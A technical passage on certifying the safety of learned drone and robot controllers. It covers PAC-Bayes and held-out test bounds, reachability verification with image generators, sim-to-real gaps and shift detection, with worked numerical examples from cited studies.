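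Testing a policy on the hardest courses found so far will usually give a higher failure rate than in deployment. If an engineer first trains the policy until it passes those courses, the measured rate will be too low. Suppose a team screens 10,000 courses, finds 100 failures and retrains until the policy passes all 100. The team can't use those 100 successes to claim a 4.5% bound on the failure rate, because it trained on those courses. It can't claim a 0.046% bound from all 10,000 either, because it used them to select the policy, and the new version may fail on courses that the old one passed.

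A fresh test removes the problem, just as it does after retuning. The team can freeze the policy and compute a valid bound from new courses drawn from D, no matter how it chose the training environments.

Pick-to-Learn is a form of hard-case mining that keeps its guarantee without a fresh test because it picks hard cases from a fixed i.i.d. pool. Its formula does not cover a program that generates new hard courses during training, because those courses do not come from such a pool.

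### Reweighting a deliberately uneven test

A tester may also want to include extra dense courses in the certification test to learn more about them. The result can still give a valid bound on the average risk if the tester knows how much more often the test includes each environment than deployment does. Each outcome receives the weight:

w(E) = probability of E in deployment / probability of E in the test

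If each test course is equally likely to be open or dense, an open course has a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and a dense one has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The average of weight times cost is an unbiased estimate of the deployment risk. The weighted costs lie between 0 and 1.9, so the tester can divide them by 1.9, apply a bound for graded costs and multiply the result by 1.9. With no failures in 1,000 flights, the bound is 1.9 × 0.46% = 0.87%, almost twice the bound from an ordinary random test.

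When there are only a few types, it is simpler to bound the risk for each one and average the bounds, weighted by the deployment proportions. For example, the policy that fails on one dense course in five and never on open ones would fail about 100 times in a test of 500 courses of each type. With δ = 0.005 for each type, the bounds are 25% for dense courses and 1.05% for open ones, so the average risk is at most 0.05 × 25% + 0.95 × 1.05% = 2.3%. An ordinary test of 1,000 courses gave bounds of 2.0% for the average and 40% for dense courses. The even split therefore gives a slightly looser bound on the average risk but a much tighter one for dense courses, the dangerous type.

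Reweighting requires known sampling probabilities, so it can't correct for courses that someone kept because the policy had crashed on them. It also fails if the test omits an environment that deployment includes. If a program changes the sampling probabilities during the test, the flights are no longer i.i.d. The tester can then use a sequential test based on Ville's inequality if the policy stays frozen and the program records the probability of each draw.

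Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, let a program learn the environment distribution along with the model. Their experiments concern image recognition, where an environment is a way of altering the pictures, such as changing the background. They prove a PAC-Bayes bound on the average risk under the learned distribution. For any other distribution G, the bound increases by:

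√( KL(G‖Π) / 2 )

Here Π is the learned distribution. This term is very conservative because it allows for every way the risk might differ between environments. If training used equal shares of open and dense courses but deployment had 95% open and 5% dense, the KL divergence would be 0.495 and the bound would rise by 50 percentage points. A team that knows both sets of proportions can get a far tighter bound by testing the drone on each type of course.

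### Dividing a fixed budget

When a program generates the environments, certification takes hardly any simulation away from training. Ferede and colleagues trained each policy for 100 million simulated steps, and a full test flight took 1,200 steps. A test of 459 flights would add about 0.6% to the steps used for training.

The split between training and testing matters when each environment is a real site that someone has to visit and scan. Suppose a team can scan 1,000 sites. Assume that training on 100 of them gives a policy with a 10% risk, and that the risk falls as training sites are added, with the exponent of 0.229 from the sidewalk robots. The table shows the bound the team should expect at 99% confidence if it uses the sites it doesn't train on for held-out testing.

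| Training sites | Test sites | True risk | Expected failures | Risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 10.0% | 90 | 12.6% |
| 250 | 750 | 8.1% | 61 | 10.8% |
| 500 | 500 | 6.9% | 35 | 10.1% |
| 700 | 300 | 6.4% | 19 | 10.4% |
| 900 | 100 | 6.0% | 6 | 14.0% |

The bound changes little between 250 and 700 training sites, so the team does not need to find the exact optimum. Training on 700 sites gives a better policy than training on 500, with almost the same bound. Training on 900 improves the policy only slightly more and leaves too few test sites to demonstrate the improvement. The exponent may be quite different for a particular drone, so the team should measure how much additional sites help before committing most of the available sites to training.

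The following procedure applies to any scarce supply of environments.

1. **Set the target.** Choose ε, δ and any types that need their own bounds. For a 1% bound, set aside at least 459 sites, or 528 per type for two types. If the supply is too small, loosen the target now or train in generated worlds and save the real sites for the test.
2. **Draw the test sites first.** Choose them at random from the full list and keep them away from everyone who works on the policy.
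3. **Train in stages.** Use half of the training sites, then all of them, and compare the two policies on a small validation set taken from the training share. Curricula and hard-case mining are both allowed here. Visit new sites before collecting more flights at old ones.
4. **Decide where the remaining money goes.** If doubling the number of training sites clearly reduced failures, buy more of them. If it did not, improve the training method or spend the money on test sites, again drawn at random.
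5. **Size the test for a realistic policy.** For a 2% bound, 228 sites are enough only if no flight fails, and a policy with a true risk of 0.5% has a 32% chance of achieving that. With 500 sites, the test can tolerate three failures and the same policy has a 76% chance of passing.
6. **Freeze the policy and test it once.** Fly it once at each site and report the bound for every type, including any that missed the target.

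## Verifying a vision-based controller in closed loop

Each test flight covers only one path. A policy that crashes from one starting position in a thousand has a 63% chance of passing 459 random test flights. Formal *verification* is a calculation that covers every starting position in a chosen set. It applies to a mathematical model of the drone, which has to include the camera and the vehicle as well as the policy.

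The *reachable set* contains all states the drone could enter within a given time from given starting states. If none of these states is a collision, the drone can't collide with anything within that time. Computing the exact set is usually impossible, so verifiers compute a larger set that is certain to contain it, called an *over-approximation*. If the larger set avoids every obstacle, the drone is safe in the model. If it touches an obstacle, the result is inconclusive, because either the drone is unsafe or the set is too large.

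### Replacing the camera with a learned generator

Engineers have equations for the vehicle's motion, and a trained network is a formula with known weights. But no equation links the vehicle's position to the image its camera captures, which also depends on things like the texture of the walls and the height of the sun. The usual solution is to train an *image generator*, a second network that imitates the camera. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes an early example from 2022 by Sydney Katz and colleagues, which produced an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image from a taxiing aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway centreline.

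The standard construction has five steps:

1. Record many camera images together with the vehicle's state at each one.
2. Train a generator that takes a state and a few extra numbers, called *latents*, and outputs an image. The latents account for differences between images of the same state, such as changes in lighting.
3. Join the generator, the policy and the equations of motion into one function from the current state to the next.
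4. Take a box of starting states and compute limits on the images, then on the commands, then on the next states.
5. Draw a new box around the next states and repeat until the flight ends, checking every box for collisions.

The fourth step is possible because most networks consist of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A verifier can bound each weighted sum exactly and enclose each nonlinear function between straight lines. It uses these bounds to calculate limits on the command from limits on the pixels.

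### Why the boxes grow

A one-dimensional example shows how an over-approximation can get out of hand. Suppose a drone flies down a corridor with walls 1 metre from the centreline. The policy estimates the drone's offset y from the image, with an error e of at most 4 centimetres, and at every step moves the drone back by half the estimate:

next offset = y − 0.5 × (y + e)

If the drone starts within 0.20 metres of the centreline, its next offset is at most 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.12 metres, and the bound shrinks with each later step.

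A simple verifier tracks only the ranges of the offset (−0.20 to 0.20 metres) and the correction (−0.12 to 0.12 metres), and ignores the fact that both depend on y. It therefore includes an impossible case in which the drone is 0.20 metres to the right and the policy moves it another 0.12 metres to the right. This puts the limit on the new offset at 0.32 metres. The next table gives the largest offset, in metres, after each step.

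| Step | Actual limit | Simple verifier | Simple verifier, start split into ten pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.18 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 4.06 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 6.11 | 1.50 |

By the fourth step, the simple verifier can no longer rule out hitting a wall, although the drone never strays further than it did at the start. Splitting the starting range into ten pieces and checking each separately extends the proof from three steps to seven. A better verifier keeps the formula for the correction as well as its limits. The terms in y then combine to 0.5y, and the computed limit equals the actual one. With a neural network, the straight-line enclosures preserve part of the relationship between the correction and y, but the computed limits are still too wide at each step, and the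 excess accumulates over the flight.

Images make the problem worse. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, measured where the excess came from in four simulated control tasks. The generator and policy together caused 67% to 78% of it on average, and the equations of motion caused the rest. For the largest starting boxes, the share due to vision was 83% to 96%. Splitting the starting box into smaller ones reduces the excess, but the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of state variables. Halving every side gives 16 boxes for four variables and 4,096 for the twelve commonly used for a quadrotor.

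### Sampling the starting states

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, combine verification with sampling. They draw N starting states at random and compute a reachable set from each, allowing for every image the generator can produce. If the proof succeeds for V of the N states, then with confidence 1 − δ:

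probability that a new start is safe for K steps ≥ V/N − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

The method is "semi-probabilistic" because the guarantee is statistical for starting states but covers the worst case for images. If the proof fails for a starting state, that counts against the policy even if the policy is safe from that state.

Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states. With δ = 0.01, the square-root term lowers the guarantee by 3.6 percentage points, so even if all 2,000 proofs succeeded, the guarantee would be only 96.4%. Binomial tail inversion could be used with this method and would give 99.8% from the same result.

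The experiments covered three tasks. In the first, an aircraft taxis along the ground in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, although the paper's abstract describes this task as landing. The second is lane following in the driving simulator CARLA, and the third is lane following by a real one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city. In each task, the vehicle had to stay within a set distance of the centreline. The policies took greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels as input, and each generator had ten latents.

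Ma and colleagues also train the policy to be easier to verify. They start with a network that imitates a conventional controller, then penalise it for wide reachable sets. Training concentrates on the starting states that are hardest to verify and gradually lengthens the horizon K. In all three tasks, the resulting policies had higher guaranteed safety than those from three existing safe-learning methods, and tracked the lane about as well. Ma and colleagues report these guarantees only as curves over K.

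The guarantee assumes that for every state and every real visual condition, some setting of the latents produces an image within a fixed distance of the real one. The verifier allows for that distance. No finite collection of photographs can establish the assumption, because it covers every state and condition. Ma and colleagues also give no measured value for the distance. The assumption is especially hard to accept for the miniature car, whose generator they adapted from the simulator using 400 hand-labelled photographs.

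A team could instead sample visual conditions and verify all starting states under each one. Suppose each condition lasts for a whole flight and the proof succeeds under 459 independently sampled conditions. Then, with 99% confidence, at most 1% of conditions would allow a collision from any starting state. This requires sampling conditions in their real-world proportions, which Ma and colleagues consider much harder than sampling starting states.

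A team can also test the generator statistically, much as conformal prediction calibrates a detector. If every real image in 459 independent flights stays within the error the verifier allowed for, the proof applies to at least 99% of new flights, with 99% confidence. But if the same policy flew all 459 flights without a collision, those flights alone would support a 1% bound on collision probability, without any generator. The generator is worth the extra work only if the team collects images from all over each site, as Dixit and colleagues did, so that the result also covers other policies.

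### World models with physical latents

Many generators, including those of Katz and Ma, are *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network, trained to detect fakes, classifies as real. Their latents have no physical meaning, so if a proof covers every latent between −0.01 and 0.01, an engineer still can't tell which weather it covers.

Akinwande and colleagues replace the GAN with a *stochastic world model*, whose latents are physical quantities. In their example, the only latent is the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. The network has 28,591 parameters, uses only operations that standard verifiers can bound, and trains in about 30 seconds. The verifier allows the sun's altitude to change at every step, which is conservative but also covers a fixed altitude.

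Akinwande and colleagues test their method on a car that must stop before it hits a stationary obstacle. The car's state is its distance from the obstacle, up to 60 metres, and its speed, up to 30 metres per second. They divide these ranges into 10,000 cells and first run simulations from each cell to look for a crash. For the remaining cells, they compute forward sets, which contain the states the car can reach from the cell at each step, and split the cell where necessary. They also work backwards from a crash to compute a backward set of all states that could lead to one. If the forward set at some intermediate step doesn't overlap the backward set, the cell is safe.

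| Generator | Safe cells | Cells with a crash | Undecided cells | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale, earlier verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale, new procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour, new procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The number of crashes is large mostly because the car cannot brake quickly enough. Full braking in this model slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from top speed. In about 32% of the grid, no controller could stop the car in time. Almost all of the undecided cells in the last row had not yet been analysed.

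The world model's images were closer to the simulator's than the colour GAN's were, but the typical pixel error was still large, at 12% of the brightness range compared with 19% for the GAN. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their generator to the camera, and all their images came from a simulator.

They also had to simplify the network that estimates distance from the image. A large network with an attention mechanism had an average error of 17 centimetres, but their procedure verified only 10 cells with it in 10 GPU-hours. With a small convolutional network, the procedure verified 120 cells in about the same time, but the average error rose to 38 centimetres. An engineer may therefore have to fly a less accurate network in order to verify it.

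### One image for each state

Geng and colleagues remove the latents. Their *deterministic world model* produces one image for each state, so the reachable sets do not have to cover variation in lighting or background. They train the model to reproduce the parts of the image that influence the policy, and penalise it when the policy's command differs between the real and generated images. Across their four tasks, the bounds on the vehicle's safety were 1.9 to 69 times tighter than with a GAN.

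Their policies took greyscale images of 96 by 96 pixels as input, and the largest tasks had four state variables. In one of these, a cart balanced a pole for 20 steps. Within 800 seconds, the method classified 92% of the starting set as definitely safe or definitely unsafe. In a braking task it did so for only 44%, even though the car always started between 6 and 8 metres from the obstacle at nearly the same speed.

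Narrower limits are useful only if the real path lies within them. In the braking task, paths computed with the world model differed from the real ones by an average of 4.5% of the state range, only slightly less than the 5.3% with the GAN. Geng and colleagues state that their proofs hold only for the model, and they expect the model to perform poorly with cluttered backgrounds or large changes in lighting.

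### Moving cut-outs instead of learning images

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) uses geometry instead of a learned generator to determine how every pixel changes with the state. It divides the scene into objects, such as a cart and a pole, and treats each as a cut-out that slides or rotates across the background. The verifier computes limits for each object's pixels, layers the objects into a complete image and passes the limits to the policy.

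This gives a true over-approximation as long as the cut-outs reproduce the camera's images. Estornell and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging a pendulum and controlling a two-link arm, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At the largest size, computing the limits on one image took 26 seconds for the arm. The reachable sets were useful for several steps but loosened over time, and tended to be looser for larger images.

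The method suits flat simulated scenes better than forests. As a drone approaches a tree, the branches shift relative to one another and hidden ones come into view. Sliding or rotating a flat cut-out cannot reproduce these changes.

### Modelling perception errors instead of images

Peper and colleagues use a perception network to estimate the vehicle's position, and they model the network's errors instead of the images it receives. They divide the state space into tiles, collect position estimates in each tile and count how often each size of error occurs. From these counts, they use Clopper–Pearson intervals to calculate a range for the probability of each error size. The resulting model is an *interval Markov decision process*, which describes the possible moves between tiles and gives a range of probabilities for each move. A program called a model checker finds the lowest probability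 of success that these ranges allow.

One test used an artificial agent that had to reach a target without hitting two barriers. The model guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%, while the agent succeeded in every test run under the same conditions. In the other test, an underpowered car had to reach a hilltop while a network estimated its position from noisy images. Starting from a nearby position at top speed, the car had at least a 99.9% probability of reaching the top. The model for this test needed 1,008 tiles, with 100 images in each.

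To check whether the model still fits in a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect new estimates there and use Bayesian statistics to compute the probability that the new error rates lie within the old ranges. For the artificial agent, this probability was between 65% and 78% when nothing had changed. It fell to zero when shifts in the estimates cut the success rate to about 50% or less. Peper and colleagues left smaller shifts out of this comparison because they could not clearly label them as inside or outside the model.

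The reported figure is the median over all tiles, so the model may fit half of them less well, but a guarantee for the whole flight requires it to fit everywhere. The model also draws visual noise independently at each step. Glare that spoils ten images in a row would violate this independence assumption even if the average error rate stayed the same.

| Study | Assumption about vision | Main example | Largest system handled |
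|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Every real image is close to one the generator can produce | Taxiing and lane following | Offset and heading; 8 × 16 greyscale pixels |
| Akinwande and colleagues | The generator matches the camera for every sun altitude | Emergency braking | Distance and speed; 32 × 32 colour pixels; 238 steps |
| Geng and colleagues | Each state has one image, and the generator reproduces it | Balancing a pole; braking | Four state variables; 96 × 96 greyscale pixels; 20 steps |
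| Estornell and colleagues | Known objects move as flat cut-outs | Two-link arm | Four state variables; 100 × 100 colour pixels; a few steps |
| Peper and colleagues | Errors depend only on the current tile, with new noise at each step | Car climbing a hill | Position and speed; 1,008 tiles; 200 steps |

None of these systems is a flying drone, and each proof, like a neural certificate, covers only the arrangement of obstacles in its model.

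### A gliding drone without a camera

Closed-loop verification can be difficult even without vision. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to verify a neural network controller for a centimetre-scale glider modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. The glider steers by shifting its centre of mass. Its controller receives six exact state variables instead of images, and the network's hidden layers contain only 11 units in total.

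Kessler and colleagues wanted to prove that the glider would reach a straight descent path from any starting state and then stay near it forever, but no available tool could do this. Marabou, which they used through an interface called Vehicle, can prove properties of the network but does not account for the differential equations of flight. CORA includes them but covers only a limited time.

The equations were too complicated for CORA, so the team simplified them. Even then, the reachable set tended to grow exponentially after relatively few steps unless the team divided the starting set into small pieces. Training the network to withstand small input changes improved its performance and robustness. But Kessler and colleagues call the benefits limited in scope and usefulness, because the tools were restrictive and the reachability calculation could cover only a small region. For a camera-equipped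 quadrotor, the analysis would also have to handle an image generator and a much larger network.

### Funnels for wind, statistics for obstacles

Verification is easier if it covers only the part of the flight that engineers can model well. *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* applies this idea to robots that choose from a set of ready-made manoeuvres. For each manoeuvre, engineers compute a *funnel*, an over-approximation of everywhere the robot could go while performing it under any disturbance in a stated set. For a drone, this set could include all winds up to a certain speed. A learned planner then uses sensor readings to choose a sequence of manoeuvres.

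With funnels, the drone fails if any part of a chosen funnel touches an obstacle, whereas in an ordinary rollout it fails only if it hits something in the wind simulated for that rollout. PAC-Bayes bounds the probability that a chosen funnel touches an obstacle in a new obstacle field. If the funnels clear every obstacle, no wind in the stated set can cause a collision.

Suppose the planner is one of 50 candidates and its funnels stay clear in all 1,000 training fields. The PAC-Bayes bound is then 1.3% with 99% confidence, which means the drone is safe in at least 98.7% of new fields in any wind within the stated limits. A bound from ordinary rollouts would limit only the collision rate averaged over winds, so every field could still have a rare gust that causes a crash.

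The stronger guarantee makes the planner more cautious. Suppose a drone is 40 centimetres wide and the wind can push it 15 centimetres to either side. Its funnel is 70 centimetres wide and fits through an 80-centimetre gap. If the guarantee must cover wind that pushes the drone twice as far, the funnel grows to 1 metre and flying through the gap counts as a failure, although most real flights would get through.

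The 2021 study demonstrated the approach in simulation, on a drone crossing obstacle fields in wind and on a car among other vehicles on a five-lane highway. The camera appears only in the rollouts, so the approach doesn't need an image generator that a verifier can analyse. It requires an accurate model of the drone's motion, and each funnel must end inside the starting region of the next. The planner must also choose the same manoeuvres wherever the wind pushes the drone within a funnel, or the check must include every sequence of manoeuvres that the wind could cause.

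### When a proof is worth its cost

Closed-loop verification is most useful when a few numbers describe the vehicle's state, the surroundings stay the same, and the vehicle repeats the task many times. A drone that lands on the same charging pad every ten minutes is a reasonable candidate, because the team can photograph the pad from many positions and in many kinds of light. Held-out testing or funnels would be better for a drone that visits a new forest every day, because closed-loop verification would need a separate image model for each forest.

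Verification may also find few failures that a thorough simulation search would miss. In the greyscale braking test of Akinwande and colleagues, simulation found crashes in 3,464 cells, and verification then took 1,043 GPU-hours to prove that all the others were safe in the model. Verification therefore found no new unsafe cells, but it ruled them out, which no amount of sampling could do.

If the image model is wrong, the proof is still correct for the model but no longer covers the real vehicle. In the corridor example, the drone stays within 20 centimetres of the centreline only because the policy never misjudges its offset by more than 4 centimetres. If glare makes the policy misjudge the offset by 2 metres in a single image, the policy moves the drone 1 metre sideways into the wall. A funnel is less vulnerable because its calculation involves no images. It still bounds how far the wind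 can push the drone during a manoeuvre, but a planner misled by glare may choose a manoeuvre that leads into a tree.

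## Carrying a guarantee from simulated to real environments

A statistical bound computed in a simulator applies only to a simulated drone in simulated places, a weakness it shares with a proof about a model. Real flights can differ from simulated ones in three ways, and each breaks a different assumption behind the bound.

| Gap | Example | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle layouts | The generator scatters trees evenly, but a plantation grows them in rows | The sampled and deployed environments come from the same D |
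| Images | A window returns no depth reading | The policy receives the same sensor readings in a real place as in its digital copy |
| Flight dynamics | A half-empty battery makes the drone turn more slowly | The same commands produce the same path |

Simulated images and dynamics still differ from real ones even if the simulated layouts are perfect. A drone may cross a simulated warehouse with exactly the right layout and crash in the real one. The bound of Majumdar and colleagues assumes that engineers can compute a policy's cost in every sampled environment, but a simulator with the wrong glare or thrust computes a cost that differs from the real one. Simulating more warehouses doesn't remove this error, since every rollout contains it.

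### Bounds that cover nearby distributions

For changes in layout, Majumdar and colleagues extend the PAC-Bayes bound to a whole family of distributions. The engineer chooses a limit B, and the bound covers every deployment distribution D′ with KL(D′‖D) ≤ B. Write R for the average cost on D and R′ for the average cost on D′. Two constraints connect them to the training cost:

kl( R̂(P) ‖ R ) ≤ [ KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N / δ) ] / N

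kl( R′ ‖ R ) ≤ B

The top line is the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound. The bottom line limits how far the crash rate can rise when the distribution changes from D to D′. This limit holds because a record of crashes contains less information than the environments themselves, so the KL divergence between the crash rates can't exceed the KL divergence between D′ and D. The robust bound is the largest R′ that satisfies both constraints for some R, which a computer finds by searching.

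Any other upper bound on R can replace the top line. Suppose a policy passes 459 held-out courses without a failure, so R is at most 1% with 99% confidence. In the test distribution 5% of courses were dense, but in deployment 10% are, and the courses within each type are unchanged. The shift is:

KL(D′‖D) = 0.10 ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.95) = 0.0207

The largest R′ with kl(R′‖0.01) ≤ 0.0207 is 3.6%. If the policy fails on one in five dense courses and never on open ones, its true risk rises from 1% to 2%, so the robust bound of 3.6% holds but is loose.

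Larger shifts weaken the guarantee more. The 1% becomes 7.2% with B = 0.0819 and 22% with B = 0.495, the shift from equal shares of open and dense courses to 95% open. For that second shift, the simpler additive term used by Matymov and colleagues would give about 51%.

### Training on small obstacles, testing on large ones

Majumdar and colleagues tested the robust bound on a simulated wheeled robot. All the cylinders in a course had the same radius, between 0.1 and 1.1 metres. The training distribution favoured small radii, while the test distribution made all radii equally likely, which raised the average radius by 11 centimetres, or 41% of the robot's radius. The KL divergence between the two distributions was 0.0819, which the team used as B.

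| Training courses | Robust bound | True cost on larger obstacles | Ordinary bound, smaller obstacles | Ordinary bound after training on larger obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 27.6% | 8.1% | 10.7% | 17.0% |
| 1,000 | 23.8% | 8.0% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| 5,000 | 19.7% | 8.2% | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| 10,000 | 18.5% | 8.0% | 6.6% | 9.6% |

The ordinary bound of 7.0% from 5,000 courses would probably be false for the larger obstacles, since even policies trained on them failed about 8% of the time. The robust bound holds, but it is more than twice the true cost at every N.

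More courses from D can't close that gap, because they tighten only the constraint on R. Even if the team had unlimited courses and knew that the cost on D was exactly 5.5%, close to the measured values, the other constraint would still allow a cost of 16.8% on D′, because the data don't show which of the permitted distributions the robot will meet. Courses from D′ itself help far more. With 500 of them, the ordinary bound was 17.0%, tighter than the robust bound from 10,000 courses from D.

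The guarantee also requires a value for the limit B. The team could calculate B in this experiment because they wrote both generators. There is no such formula for real deployments, and B depends on the whole environment, not just on how different it looks. If the program had drawn a separate radius for each of 20 cylinders, the same change in radii would have given a KL divergence of 20 × 0.0819 = 1.64, and a bound of 7% on D would have become about 80% on D′.

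If deployment includes something the generator never produces, such as a cylinder 1.2 metres in radius, the KL divergence is infinite and no finite B can bound it. The same problem rules out the method for most differences between rendered and real images, because the simulator will almost never produce the exact pixels of a real photograph.

A team can estimate B when the shift involves only one countable property. For example, it could count the dense sites on its job list from aerial photographs, put a confidence interval around their share, and reserve part of δ for that estimate. The calculation still assumes that dense sites resemble the dense courses in the test. A few dozen scans are realistically too few to estimate B for complete layouts, and a team with hundreds of scans could test the policy in them directly.

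Other certificates have the same kind of condition. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) train a drone to withstand false satellite-navigation signals. Their certificate bounds the performance loss only if an attack produces learning errors distributed much like those in the last stage of training.

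### The real flights of the Parrot Swing

The Parrot Swing trials tested how well a guarantee obtained in simulation holds under real flight dynamics. Majumdar and colleagues modelled the drone as moving at 2 metres per second at a fixed height, with two numbers describing how its heading responds to commands. They fitted these numbers to recorded flights. The real drone also had to take off, land safely and receive its commands over Bluetooth ten times a second.

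The trials did not test the gap between simulated and real images, because the Swing has no sensor for detecting obstacles. A motion-capture system tracked the drone and the cylinders, and a computer on the ground calculated the distances that a 40-ray depth sensor on the drone would have measured. The policy received these distances, so glare, blur and missing depth readings could not affect it.

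The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real trials, compared with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. If the trials were independent draws from one distribution of real courses, the exact two-sided 95% interval for the success rate runs from 68.3% to 98.8%. The one-sided 99% upper bound on the failure rate is 35.8%, more than three times the 11.4% bound from simulation.

The flights rule out a collapse in performance, because a drone that succeeded on half of all real courses would get through at least 18 of 20 only about 0.02% of the time. But 20 flights are too few to confirm the 11.4% limit on the failure rate. Confirming it from real flights alone, at 99% confidence, would take 39 flights without a failure. If the real success rate is 90%, it would typically take more than 2,000 flights, because the test would have to distinguish a failure rate of 10% from one of 11.4%.

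### Generated courses for the prior, real ones for the bound

With few real environments, a team can let a generator do most of the training and save the real data for the bound. Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*, do this with PAC-Bayes:

1. Generate 50 datasets of 50 artificial courses each.
2. Train one network on each dataset, with a fixed random seed.
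3. Use the 50 networks as the prior, and compute the posterior and the bound from the N real environments, as Veer and Majumdar did.

The bound applies to the distribution of the real environments, however unrealistic the generator is, because a poor prior can only loosen it.

In the drone example, the "real" environments were themselves simulated tunnels with 23 cylinders, and the generator produced tunnels with a different number. The next table compares the results for a 30-cylinder generator with those of Veer and Majumdar, who trained the prior on 480 of the "real" environments. The cost is the fraction of manoeuvres the drone did not complete.

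| Real environments | Generated prior: bound | Generated prior: true cost | Split data: bound | Split data: true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 20.9% | 13.8% | 29.8% | 19.7% |
| 1,480 | 19.6% | 13.8% | 26.0% | 18.3% |
| 4,480 | 16.8% | 13.9% | 21.5% | 18.4% |

With 980 environments, the bound improved by 8.9 percentage points, and about two-thirds of that came from a better policy. The rest came from a smaller gap between the bound and the true cost, as expected when the bound uses all 980 environments instead of 500.

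The best bound came from a generator whose environments were harder than the real ones, not from the generator that matched them most closely. Agarwal and colleagues tried six settings between 10 and 30 cylinders, and the bounds generally improved as the number of cylinders increased. Choosing the best of six bounds requires a Bonferroni correction, but this would add less than one percentage point to the 20.9% bound.

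The only hardware tests used a robot arm that grasps mugs. The prior came from hollow cylinders, and the bound came from 500 digital mugs, with a guaranteed success rate of 94.6%. The arm succeeded in 29 of 30 real grasps, which used ten mugs three times each. Even if all 30 grasps were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the real success rate would extend down to 82.8%, below the guaranteed rate.

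A bound's scope also depends on which parts of the environment are real. If a team scans 40 buildings and flies a simulated drone in the scans, the bound applies to real layouts but only to the simulator's images and dynamics. For the bound to cover real images and dynamics as well, the team has to fly a real drone in the buildings.

### Pairing real tests with simulated ones

Real flights are expensive, so it would be useful if simulation could reduce the number needed without the engineer having to trust the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this by running some tests twice, once in reality and once in a digital copy of the same set-up. Their method, SureSim, corrects a large simulated average by the error measured in the pairs:

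estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

Suppose a drone succeeds on 92% of 1,000 simulated courses. The team also flies the real drone on 60 of those courses, chosen at random, and its success rate is 5 percentage points lower than in simulation on the same 60. Subtracting this gap from 92% gives an estimated real success rate of 87%. A simulator that is consistently too optimistic doesn't bias the estimate, because the paired tests measure the excess and the estimate subtracts it. SureSim then computes a confidence interval that is valid for a finite number of tests.

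The interval becomes narrower only if the simulator predicts which individual tests will go well. If real and simulated scores have the same variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is:

variance of (real − simulated) = 2(1 − ρ)σ²

This is smaller than σ², the variance of the real scores, only if ρ is above one half. Badithela and colleagues found a similar pattern with a robot arm that had to pick up and place objects. Each interval used 60 pairs and had 90% confidence.

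| Policy and test | Correlation | Saving in real tests |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one object, tested on many | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

In the top row, adding 700 simulated objects reduced the interval's width from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simulating more objects would have helped little, because the uncertainty in the 60 measured differences sets a lower limit on the width. Even these correlations required using the same random seeds in both worlds and averaging each simulated result over 20 slightly different starting positions.

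The guarantee requires the extra simulated tests to come from the same population as the pairs. Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet this condition, because no large collection of real objects with matching digital models exists. They took the extra models from a separate library and removed those with no real counterpart.

The rarity of crashes would create a further difficulty for a drone team. If collisions are equally rare in reality and simulation, the correlation between real and simulated outcomes is roughly the share of real crashes that the simulator also produces on the same courses. The simulator would have to reproduce more than half of the individual crashes before it saved any flights, which would be difficult when a gust or a reflection determines whether a drone crashes. The savings on the robot arm also came from graded scores, which contain more information per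 test than a record of rare crashes.

### Detecting a shift from the results of new flights

Once a drone is in use, its results can show whether the guarantee still applies. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) compare the average cost of n new flights with PAC-Bayes limits on the cost in training. They use a disintegrated bound because the drone flies one fixed policy. They count a change as a shift only if it raises the expected cost, so new wallpaper that doesn't affect the drone's performance should not trigger an alarm.

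The detector needs a margin for luck in the new flights:

margin = √( ln(1/δ′) / (2n) )

The test reports a shift if the average new cost exceeds the upper limit from training by more than the margin. It reports no harmful shift if the average is below the lower limit by at least the margin. Otherwise it reports "unknown". The probability of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′, where δ belongs to the training bound. The same formula limits the probability of wrongly reporting no harmful shift.

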